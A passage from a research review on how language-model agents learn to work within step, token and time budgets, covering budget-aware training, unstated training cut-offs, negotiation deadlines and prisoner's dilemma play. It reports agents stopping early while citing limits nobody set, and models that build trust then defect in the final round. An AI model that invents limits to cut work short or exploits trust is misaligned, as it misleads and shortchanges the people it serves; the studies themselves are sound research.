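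The table leaves out runs that went over budget, so some of the increase in batching at tight budgets could come from selection. A run that combines more calls is more likely to finish in ten steps, so an agent whose batching varied at random would appear to batch more when the budget was small. The control doesn't help to rule this out, since its batching hardly varied. Average spending is some evidence against selection, because it includes the overspent runs and also changed with the stated number of steps.

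Budgets for API calls gave a different result. The agents trained with penalties used many more calls on harder tasks, but changed their usage comparatively little with the stated allowance. The better rewards still improved success and compliance over the control. Much of that improvement could come from avoiding unnecessary calls whatever the budget, such as looking up the same documentation twice. This behavior is closer to following a learned default than to pacing calls to fit the budget, although the default varies with the task.

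The control is evidence against the simplest version of the instructed-constraint explanation, that a limit in the prompt is enough to make an agent pace itself. The control model had a limit, a running count, advice on saving steps and an order to stay within the budget. The untrained models also did poorly. With a budget of 36 steps, more than any used in training, the 9B model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. Larger commercial models have responded to similar messages without extra training by the researchers who tested them, but their developers may already have trained them to do so.

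A learned default length doesn't explain the step results either. The program drew budgets independently of tasks, so if an agent had always stopped at the same step, or at one that depended only on the task, the number of steps it took would not have varied with the budget. The agents followed the stated budget because training had rewarded them for doing so.

### Unfamiliar budgets and unfamiliar tasks

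With only six training budgets, an agent could learn a separate way of working for each. Lamb and colleagues therefore tested the 9B model on 13 step budgets from 4 to 36, seven of which it had not seen in training. The better rewards kept their advantage over the control at these budgets. The API-call tests also went above and below the training range, but the token tests stayed inside it, and the BabyAI tests included no unfamiliar budgets.

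The agents combined fewer calls with a budget of 32 steps than with 10 or 15, so they responded sensibly to a budget they had not trained on. However, 32 is only slightly above the highest training budget, 29, and an agent that treated every large number like 29 would have done much the same.

The researchers then tested the AppWorld agents, without further training, on 417 harder tasks, some with apps that had not appeared in training. They also tested them on ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts, with step budgets from 2 to 14. In both tests, the better agents generally succeeded within budget more often than the control, and they also complied with the budget more often.

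These transfer results are weaker evidence of budget sensitivity than they first appear. Lamb and colleagues report only the two success and compliance measures for them, not spending or batching at each budget. An agent that had learned to combine calls on every task would beat the control on ASTRA even if it ignored its budget. The ability to finish in few steps clearly carried over. Sensitivity to the budget probably did too, but comparing calls per step at budgets of 4 and 14 would show whether it did. The ASTRA setup was also made to resemble AppWorld's, with agents writing Python in the same way and reading the same budget instructions.

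### Deadlines in seconds

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work within a time limit, which is harder to track than a number of steps. For reasoning problems, the prompt gives the limit in seconds, and the model can get the elapsed time only by calling a timer. In one example with a limit of 5.31 seconds, the model calls the timer at 0.54 seconds, calculates that about 4.77 seconds remain, and finishes after a second call.

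The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions that met their deadlines. They then used reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers. A wrong answer on time earned a small fixed reward, and a correct answer on time earned a larger one plus a bonus that grew with the share of the time used. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, without time constraints, from the same starting point. They then gave each version 75% of the time that a model had taken without a limit.

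| Version of Qwen3-8B | On time, AIME | On time, GPQA Diamond | On time, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Or reinforcement learning with deadlines | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

MATH and AIME consist of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of science questions. On the maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning undid much or all of the improvement from imitation. Similarly, in the AppWorld control, training on success alone made the model batch less than it originally had. The comparison here is less controlled than the one in AppWorld, because training "without time constraints" may have removed the deadline from the prompt as well as from the reward. The numbers are also small, since a year's AIME has 30 problems and the gap between the last two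 rows there is about six problems.

The model trained with deadlines in the reward also reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the original Qwen models reasoned only slightly longer. The bonus for using the available time gave the trained model a direct incentive to reason for longer.

Some models had little chance to adapt to the deadline because they rarely checked the time. Qwen3-14B called a tool in at most 10% of runs on each of the three tests, while the model trained on deadlines called one in every run. A late answer from a model that never checked the time doesn't show that it disregarded information about an approaching deadline.

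To imitate faster and slower computers, Ma and colleagues also multiplied the generation time by a factor before reporting it to the model in training. The same amount of reasoning could therefore take different amounts of reported time, so the model had to go by the timer rather than the length of its own output. The deadline that determined the reward presumably ran on the same adjusted time, so the timer was accurate for that deadline and this wasn't quite a test with a false clock.

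### Taking the countdown away

Lamb and colleagues didn't test how their trained agents behave without the budget message or with a false figure in it. They also didn't test the count separately from the advice that came with it, and they say their results therefore apply to the prompts and the training together. Without the message, the agents might go back to one call a step, or they might keep the habits they learned in training.

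In the closest test, *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the countdown from search agents' prompts during training but left the total. In the first phase, the agent saw its used, remaining and total searches at every step, along with a prompt to consider whether another search was worthwhile. In the second, it saw only the total, drawn from one to five searches. The reward favoured correct answers that left searches unused, so a correct answer after two of five searches scored better on efficiency than one after four.

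The researchers compared this agent with a second one that had the countdown and the reasoning prompt throughout training. When they removed both aids for testing, the second agent's accuracy fell noticeably, most at low budgets. The first agent, which had already trained without the aids, did better at every budget, and restoring them did not improve its results further. A third agent, which never had the aids in training, did worst overall.

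An agent can come to depend on a countdown, and a change in training can end that dependence. The agent that had the countdown throughout training did worse when it was removed, which at least roughly fits the prediction for an instructed constraint. But the reasoning prompt was removed at the same time, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of pacing. The agent that finished its training without the countdown continued to perform well without one, but this needn't mean that it had learned a default length or a deadline inside the goal. It still had the total, and it could easily count the searches in its transcript because there were at most five.

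Sun and colleagues also tested budgets of six to eight searches, beyond the training range. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while the strongest comparison model levelled off at around 37%. They think the agent had learned to allocate searches in proportion to its budget. The gain is small, and it doesn't show how many of the extra searches the agent made.

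### After the budget reaches zero

Gate gives no reward for a task completed after the budget runs out, while Sigmoid-Gate still gives some. If agents simply adopted the goal their reward described, one trained with Gate would stop pursuing the task once the budget ran out, while one trained with Sigmoid-Gate would often continue if it was close to finishing.

Lamb and colleagues found that when agents trained with Gate and Gate-Neg went over budget, they generally didn't go over by much, although neither reward gets worse with a larger overspend. The agents may have given up once the budget was gone, or they may have planned to finish in time and missed by a step or two. The share of overspent runs that ended in success would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report it.

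Every prompt told the agent to stay strictly within the budget, so even an agent that always gave up when its budget ran out might only be following instructions. To find out whether it cared about what happens after the run, an experimenter would have to offer it a choice with later effects, such as the one involving the machine that can keep working unattended. AppWorld and BabyAI offer no such choice because they score the agent on its assigned task and then end the episode.

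## Limits enforced in training but never stated

Lamb and colleagues' control agent read its budget at every step but mostly ignored it, because exceeding it did not affect its reward. Conversely, a limit can affect which attempts earn reward but never appear in the input. This is common because developers who use reinforcement learning typically set a maximum length and cut off anything longer, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *DAPO*. A model may then learn to stop early without reading a budget.

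### How a cut-off becomes a habit

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, and training cuts each one off at ten steps. The prompt describes the task but doesn't mention the limit. Two attempts succeed, in 6 and 9 steps, and one fails after 8. The fourth would have succeeded at step 14, but it ends at step 10 with no reward.

A common training method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. The scores below assume a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

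| Attempt | Score with no limit | Score with a ten-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 6 steps | +0.58 | +1 |
| Succeeds in 9 steps | +0.58 | +1 |
| Would succeed in 14 steps | +0.58 | −1 |
| Fails in 8 steps | −1.73 | −1 |

The 14-step attempt may have been careful work, such as going back to check a second source, but under the limit it scores the same as the failure, so training makes attempts like it less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model comes to do less of whatever makes attempts long, and it continues to work that way after the limit is removed.

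Some methods train the agent to imitate only successful attempts. With these methods, the limit removes the long successful attempt from the training examples, so their average length drops from 9.7 steps to 7.5.

A 6-step success counts the same as a 9-step one under both methods. But attempts vary in length, so an agent that usually takes nine steps will sometimes need eleven and exceed the limit. It gets more reward if it leaves some margin, so it may learn to finish well below the limit.

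### DAPO's penalty for overlong answers

Lamb and colleagues adapted one of their penalties from DAPO, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Yu and colleagues used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 maths problems. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The method then adds a length penalty *p*, which depends on the number of tokens written, *y*:

*p* = 0, if *y* ≤ 16,384

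*p* = (16,384 − *y*) / 4,096, if 16,384 < *y* ≤ 20,480

*p* = −1, if *y* > 20,480

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the penalty grows over the last fifth of the available length.

| Tokens written | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the model has written 16,384 tokens and would answer correctly with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> if it stopped now, or *p*<sub>2</sub> if it wrote another 2,048. Its expected reward is 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1 if it stops and 2*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1.5 if it continues. Continuing increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. Without the penalty, any increase in that chance would be enough.

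Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to make training more stable, rather than to shorten answers. They were concerned that a flat penalty for cut-off answers would punish sound reasoning just for being long, which could confuse the model. They first left cut-off answers out of the training signal, which raised accuracy on AIME problems from 30% to 36%. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%.

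The model's answers got longer during training despite the penalty. A limit far above a model's usual length affects few answers at first, and longer reasoning earned more reward. So a length limit in training doesn't by itself imply that the model learned to be brief.

DAPO is only partial evidence about unstated limits. Yu and colleagues describe no message that tells the model its limit, and the sample questions they print contain none, but they don't print the full training prompt. They also don't test whether the trained model stops at around 16,000 tokens when it has room for more. The penalty is optional, so knowing that a developer used DAPO doesn't establish that the model was trained with the penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, uses DAPO as its default algorithm, but with a reward based only on whether the answer is correct.

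### ThinkPrune and a limit that shrinks

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a cut-off to shorten reasoning. Its training method discards everything a model writes past the limit before checking the answer, so a correct answer that comes after the limit earns 0. Three models were trained on 2,470 competition problems, either with a single limit or with one that fell in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

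Every training prompt included a sentence that stated the current token limit and asked the model to stay within it. Hou and colleagues don't say whether they kept this sentence in their tests, where the model could write up to 32,768 tokens.

The results are still informative because they fit neither strict obedience nor a habit of stopping at a fixed length. These are the average lengths for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

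| Problems | Before | 4,000-token limit | Limit lowered to 2,000 | Share of original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,560 | 2,709 | 1,938 | 35% |
| AMC | 10,030 | 4,388 | 3,039 | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 11,526 | 5,529 | 3,687 | 32% |
| AIME | 15,484 | 8,301 | 5,631 | 36% |

On AIME, the hardest set, the model wrote nearly three times its last training limit. A few answers that reached the 32,768-token cap could account for part of that. But the model also cut its reasoning by about two thirds on every set, regardless of its original length, which suggests that it had learned to reason more concisely on problems of any size.

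Consistent with this, the model used phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction much less often on MATH-500, phrases that signal checking slightly less often, and phrases tied to the calculation itself slightly more often. Average accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% before training to 57.4% after. For QwQ-32B, a larger model, average length fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%.

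Halving the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens shortened the small model's average output by only 11%, to 4,650 tokens, when Hou and colleagues trained it directly at the lower limit. Lowering the limit to 2,000 in stages brought the average down to 3,574. The staged model also went through more rounds of training, and after each round the researchers kept the version with the shortest answers among those with acceptable accuracy on a separate set of problems. It would therefore be hard to infer the limit a model trained under from its usual output length.

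Han and colleagues' post-trained model also learned to be brief from short examples alone, so a cut-off isn't the only way to teach brevity.

### Web agents with short and long step limits

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) comes closest to directly testing an unstated limit. The researchers trained agents to use websites by clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and searching. Each agent started from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and learned by imitating its own successful runs. They varied how many steps an agent could take in each training run.

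The first experiments used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The published prompt doesn't mention a step limit and tells the agent to answer only after it has met every requirement of the task. The agent could see its past actions, so it could have counted its steps, but the prompt gave it no limit to compare the count with.

Shen and colleagues trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps and tested them with a limit of 30. Most tasks need about 6 steps. The agent trained with the 5-step limit learned quickly, then got worse with more training, and it often stopped too early with 25 more steps available. An agent that was only following its instructions would have kept going, unless it wrongly believed it had finished.

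A habit of stopping may not explain all of that agent's decline. Shen and colleagues point out that a short limit also produces fewer and shorter successful runs, so the agent had much less to learn from. The training limit made little difference to success on the forum, where tasks are simpler, but agents trained with longer limits did better on the site-management tasks, which require more exploration.

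Training with a long limit of 20 steps caused different problems. The agent learned slowly, and early in training it tended to treat going back and trying random links as actions that led to success. Imitation copies every action in a successful run, including the useless ones, and longer runs have room for more useless actions.

The researchers' solution was to start with a short limit and lengthen it. They compared a schedule that added one step per round (10, 11, 12 and so on) with a faster one (10, 20, then 30). After ten rounds, the agent trained on the faster schedule completed 32.25% of the test tasks, and the agent trained on the slower one completed 29.50%, a gap of less than two tasks on a 62-task test. The slower schedule had reached only 19 steps by then, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pace or the final limit mattered more.

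The full tests used all 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Training limit | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10 steps, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Shen and colleagues also tracked the WebVoyager agents' behavior during training. With a limit of 10 steps, the agent took fewer and fewer steps, and the share of its actions spent going back or starting a new web search shrank. With a limit of 30 throughout, the number of steps rose sharply and the agent explored aimlessly. With the rising limit, runs first became shorter, then lengthened once the limit reached 30, and backtracking and searching increased at the same time. The agent also wrote less reasoning per step.

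One task was to find the baking temperature of a highly rated apple pie recipe with at least 50 reviews. Early in training, when the limit was short, the agent kept retrying the first recipe it found. Later, it gave up on a recipe that a pop-up blocked, tried another that listed no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met every condition. On simpler tasks, it still took a direct route. Its longer runs weren't always better, since it sometimes returned to the search engine repeatedly instead of recovering from an error on the site.

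The limit changed which methods the agent used, and the length of a run depended on those methods and on the task, so the agent hadn't learned a fixed number of steps here either. The agent trained with a 10-step limit also did better than the untrained model, so fewer steps didn't always mean an agent had stopped too soon.

When an agent announced that it had finished, the harness could partly override the agent's bias towards stopping with a message asking it to look at the page again and reconsider. One such message raised the untrained model's success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%. The message also helped the agents trained with the rising limit, especially early in training, when Shen and colleagues say the bias was stronger.

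### Working far beyond the training limit

An experimenter can find a model's default length only by raising the cap until the model stops by itself. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) did this with small reasoning models that bid in auctions. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 969 on one set of auctions, but this doesn't show that it was pacing itself, because 73% of its attempts ran into the cap. With a cap of 4,096, it nearly always stopped on its own, and its median length was 1,226 tokens.

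However, a model's default output length doesn't show what caused it. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which accepts up to 262,144 tokens of context. On problems from HMMT, an American maths competition, 99% of its attempts ended within 16,000 tokens. They took this as a sign that the model was trained with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, though Qwen's developers haven't published one. That inference is reasonable for choosing an experimental setting, but because the limit was inferred from the lengths, it can't be evidence that the limit caused them. About half of the attempts ended within 4,000 tokens and 80% within 8,000, so the model didn't usually write until it neared 16,000.

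Wu and colleagues identify two ways in which models fail beyond their training limit. Some stop early because only answers that finished within the limit earned reward. Others continue, but their reasoning becomes repetitive because training never covered text that long. Only the first is a habit of stopping, so poor results on long tasks don't by themselves show that a model has this habit. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-action examples failed on longer tasks, while models trained on sixteen-action examples completed most sixteen-action tasks. The model was trained to imitate worked examples, with no reward or penalty for its own attempts, so the short examples alone could explain the failure.

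Wu and colleagues get past the limit by dividing the work into passes. In each pass, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens and writes a short summary. The program then discards the reasoning, and the model starts the next pass from the summary. The researchers also trained a version of the model to use these summaries better, still with at most 16,000 tokens per pass. Its accuracy on HMMT rose from 40% with one pass to nearly 70% with 32 passes, or 512,000 tokens in total.

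The model therefore kept improving its answer over a total length 32 times that of a training pass. But the program started each new pass, much as BATS kept its search agent working by starting new attempts. The result shows that a default length for one pass doesn't have to limit the whole job, though the model might not have continued on its own.

In this training, each pass earned reward only for its own answer, even though later passes would build on it. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the model has no incentive to explore something that would help only later. A model trained this way could learn to give later passes no weight, or it could simply try to solve the problem on each pass, and both would earn the same reward.

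### Limits that nobody gave the agent

An agent might also explain an early stop by citing a time or token limit that its user never set, which would look like evidence that it had internalized a deadline. Solid evidence of such invented limits is scarce, because it requires both a transcript and the agent's full input, including anything the provider added. Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 made precise but low estimates of its remaining tokens, but its account includes neither.

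*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models listing the moves of a long puzzle solution stop before their context window is full, because of "actual token limits or perceived ones". The puzzles take 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves at size *N*, so at 10 tokens a move, size 10 needs about 10,000 tokens and size 13 needs about 82,000. The paper infers the perceived limits from where the output ends and from the models' ability to write a short program that solves the puzzle. But a short program is arguably a better answer than a list of 8,191 moves, so a model could write one without perceiving any limit.

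When an agent does mention a limit, the words could come from ordinary human writing. People often say they ran out of time or space, and a model trained on their text may repeat the phrase where a person would.

A limit in training could also contribute by creating a habit of stopping, which the agent then explains. But reinforcement learning gives the model only a reward, and the text it reads need not include a figure such as 20,480. The model would have no obvious way to learn the number, so a vague remark about running out of space would fit this cause better than an exact figure.

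The limit may also be real but invisible to the user. A user who doesn't know about Anthropic's automatic countdown could easily think the agent had made up the number of tokens it had left. The harness can also shorten or lengthen a run. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT models take about 2.5 times as many turns in Anthropic's Claude Code as in OpenAI's Codex, which often stops at a certain time.

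Each cause suggests a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Human phrasing | Run the model as it was before reinforcement learning | The remark already appears |
| Limit in training | Train copies that differ only in an unstated limit | The remark comes sooner with a shorter limit |
| Unseen message | Record the full input, then remove any message about limits | The remark disappears |

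### A habit of stopping and a deadline in the goal

The web agent trained with 5 steps had no stated limit. All the successes in its training were short, so it could produce short runs without predicting when a run would end or assigning zero value to later outcomes.

Stopping early is also odd for an agent whose deadline is the end of the run. If the run is still going after ten steps, more work still counts, so an agent with this goal should continue, whereas an agent that stops out of habit may leave the task unfinished. If the deadline is instead a fixed point, such as the tenth step, both agents would stop there, and an experimenter would need to offer a choice with later effects to tell them apart.

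An experimenter could test whether an agent trained under an unstated ten-step limit has learned a deadline or only a habit of stopping at around ten steps. At step three, the experimenter offers the agent a trade in which it gives up 1 unit now and receives 5 units at a later step, whether or not it is still working by then. The experimenter varies only the step at which the 5 units arrive. An agent with a deadline at step ten should accept if they arrive at step nine and refuse if they arrive at step eleven. An agent with only the habit would have no reason to change its answer so sharply. If training created the deadline, a second copy of the agent trained with a 20-step limit should change its answer at around step 20.

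The trade has to be unlike anything in training. If the training tasks had included investments whose returns sometimes came after the cut-off, the agent would have received no reward for those late returns, and it could have learned to refuse such investments without having any deadline in its goal.

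## Deadlines in negotiations, repeated games and tasks under pressure

An agent that knows when its run will end may change how it treats people and rules, as well as how fast it works. Human negotiators tend to make concessions and settle as a deadline approaches, and people playing a repeated game cooperate less towards the last round. Researchers have looked for similar changes in language-model agents, and have tested whether agents under pressure to finish will do things their instructions forbid.

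### Two agents and a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and location. Each had a private table of what every option was worth to it, and some trades benefited both. On its turn, an agent could make an offer, accept the other's last offer, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

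Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the harness also deducted the time each message would take to say at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explained this rule. In the control condition, the prompt stated the total time once. In the countdown condition, every message from the other side also came with the time remaining, such as "(137 seconds left)". Another set of runs replaced the clock with a limit of 5 to 9 turns. These are the results for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

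| Limit | Pairs that reached a deal |
|---|---|
| Seconds, total stated once | 4% |
| Seconds, with the time left at every turn | 32% |
| Turns | 98% to 100% |

The model could clearly negotiate. With a limit of five turns, 99% of pairs reached a deal. In the few turn-limited runs without a deal, one agent had deliberately walked away, so no pair ran out of turns. Pairs in the control condition also had enough time. They exchanged an average of 6.7 messages of about 93 words each, and five messages of that length take about 186 seconds to say. If messages in the five-turn runs were about as long, most pairs could have settled within even the shortest time limit.

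The countdown mainly affected whether agents accepted offers. Pairs with and without it wrote about the same number of words and made offers worth about the same. But for offers of the same value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher with the countdown. Agents in the control condition were letting good deals expire. Their final offers were worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 for their two alternatives.

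The speech rule doesn't explain the difference. When Sehgal and colleagues removed it and shortened the limits, the countdown still raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds and from 83% to 96% at 60 seconds. The effect was much weaker in a second, harder negotiation, where agents reached no deals in the control condition and 3% to 5% did with the countdown at the longer limits.

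### Knowing the time and acting on it

An agent might miss a deadline because it loses track of time, or because it never considers how the deadline should affect its next move. Using a turn limit doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent no longer has to estimate time and long messages no longer bring the deadline closer.

Sehgal and colleagues therefore tried replacing the countdown with the line "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" at every turn. Pairs given this line made more deals than pairs given the countdown, even though the line didn't include the time left and was misleading early on, when most of the time remained. Urging GPT-5.1-chat-latest to settle seems to have helped it reach deals more than giving it the exact time.

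Repeating the total time at every turn had much less effect. It helped two of three OpenAI models slightly and GPT-5-mini not at all, and it never matched the countdown. The researchers also told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves by counting the words so far, dividing by 2.5 words a second and subtracting the result from the total, and then to choose a strategy accordingly.

| Model | Total stated once | Countdown | Agent estimates the time left |
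|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the real countdown, although the formula ignores the time the model takes to generate its messages. It could have done this calculation in the control condition, since the prompt gave it the total and the speaking rate. So its main problem was probably that it didn't check the time, or didn't act on it. The models that rationed web searches in *To Call or Not to Call* also failed to work out what they had left, but nobody had given them a method.

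Telling GPT-5-mini to track the time made it reach fewer deals. Without the speech rule, 95% to 98% of control pairs reached a deal, compared with 21% to 60% of pairs given the instruction. The model already wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per message, so the extra calculation may have used up the time that tracking was meant to save.

Reasoning time also limits what we can conclude from the other comparisons. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only 2.5 messages in a typical negotiation, so it had few chances to react to a countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in at most 3.7% of runs. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that it negotiated poorly, but its long messages also limited it to about three per negotiation. In Cognition's work, the same model rushed to finish as its context window filled, so an agent that hurries under one kind of limit may not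 hurry under another. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of ten model configurations.

The instructions in every timed run gave the total time, so the experiment didn't test an unannounced limit. It also didn't test choices with effects after the deadline. The two conditions differed only in the countdown message, so a habit of negotiating for a certain length can't explain the countdown's effect. The control condition shows that an agent can have a deadline in its instructions and still fail to act on it.

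### Time limits when tools are slow

The total time an agent takes includes both the time it spends writing and the time it spends waiting for its tools to respond. Ma and colleagues, who trained a model to meet deadlines measured in seconds, also varied the tools' response time. They used old text adventure games, in which an agent types actions and earns points for progress, and added either no delay to each action or a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds.

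With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions at one of four games. It wrote faster, so it could take more actions. With 50-second delays, all the models took about the same number of actions, and the largest did best in all four games. An agent's score under a time limit therefore depends on both its speed and how it responds to the limit.

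The model that Ma and colleagues trained scored 27.5 on the game Zork1, compared with 2.3 for the original Qwen3-8B. All four test games were also in the training set, so the gain may come from learning the games rather than learning to manage time.

The reasoning tests are more informative about the clock itself. As in the negotiations, an agent could check the time and still miss the deadline. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer in every run but finished only 33% of AIME maths problems on time when it had three quarters of its usual time. On a set of science questions, GPT-5.1 checked the timer in only 8% of runs and finished 48% on time, compared with 43% for DeepSeek. The prompt told both models to treat time as their "most critical resource".

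Ma and colleagues ran the reasoning problems without a limit, but they used those runs to set the deadlines. None of the choices in the tasks had effects after the time ran out.

### Why a known last round matters

A deadline gives both sides in a negotiation a reason to agree, but it gives players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a reason to stop cooperating. In each round of the game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and usually score as follows.

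| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this, because a player who defects now may face retaliation later. But suppose both players know the match has ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both should defect then. Cooperating in round nine can't change what happens in round ten, so both should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points instead of 30. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal version of this proof for a simpler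 game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another.

The full argument requires each player to expect the other to reason the same way. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. A player who sees the reason to defect in the last round may therefore still cooperate until then.

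When the end is uncertain, the argument has no starting point, because the players never know that a round is the last. Suppose the match ends with probability *p* after each round, so it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. The partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, or 3/*p* on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/*p* on average. Cooperation earns more when *p* is below one half.

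| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

An agent would defect in the last round whether it wants points in this match or points for all time, because the choice has no effects after the game ends, as with the machine that runs only while an agent operates it. Last-round defection therefore doesn't require a goal with an internal deadline.

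### Varying the chance that a match ends

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten classic strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. Before every move, the model read the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after that round. The prompt told it to maximise its total score and to write out its reasons before choosing. These are the shares of moves on which each model cooperated.

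| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, and cooperated on 95.8% of its moves.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the calculation above implies it should, and nearly stopped cooperating when the chance of the game ending rose above one half. GPT-4o mini didn't adapt. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the researchers gave successful players more copies and unsuccessful ones fewer. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

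Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that GPT-4o mini cooperated more as matches got shorter. It may have done so because, when most matches last one round, the cooperation rate mostly reflects the opening move, and a model that opens by cooperating has few chances to retaliate. Each tournament also ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed between phases, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. Gemini's fall from 76.8% to 2.2% is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

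The models' written reasons followed the same pattern. Two other language models read a 10% sample of almost 32,000 explanations and marked whether each mentioned how long the match might last. Where they agreed, Gemini mentioned it in 65% of explanations when the match had a 10% chance of ending, 55% with a 25% chance and 99% with a 75% chance. The rate for OpenAI's models fell as the chance of ending rose, from 58% to 43% to 30%, though the last figure is three explanations out of ten. The researchers report overall rates of 94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI, which are higher than these counts would give.

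Mentioning the horizon didn't always affect the choice. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini wrote that the game had a 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust" if the game continued. In the sample from that tournament, there was only one case in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. It had miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperation would have been reasonable in a 4-round match.

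Payne and Alloui-Cros take the error as a sign that the written reasons shape the decisions. The error fits that view well, but it is a single case. Their other evidence is mostly correlational. For example, at a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated less often when it mentioned the horizon (62.5%) than when it didn't (81.6%). A model inclined to defect for some other reason might cite the horizon as a justification. Giving the model a false probability would be a better test.

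Every prompt in every tournament stated the real probability. A move had effects after the match, since scores determined how many copies of a player entered the next phase. But the prompt covered only the match, so the models had no reason to take those effects into account.

### Newer models and the final round

The models in those tournaments are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games, with 7,668 sequences of play. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation dropped to 0% in round ten. The paper calls models with this pattern strategic exploiters, because they build trust and then take advantage of it in the last round. Another group still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma, which is more than the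 strategic exploiters but much less than the other group.

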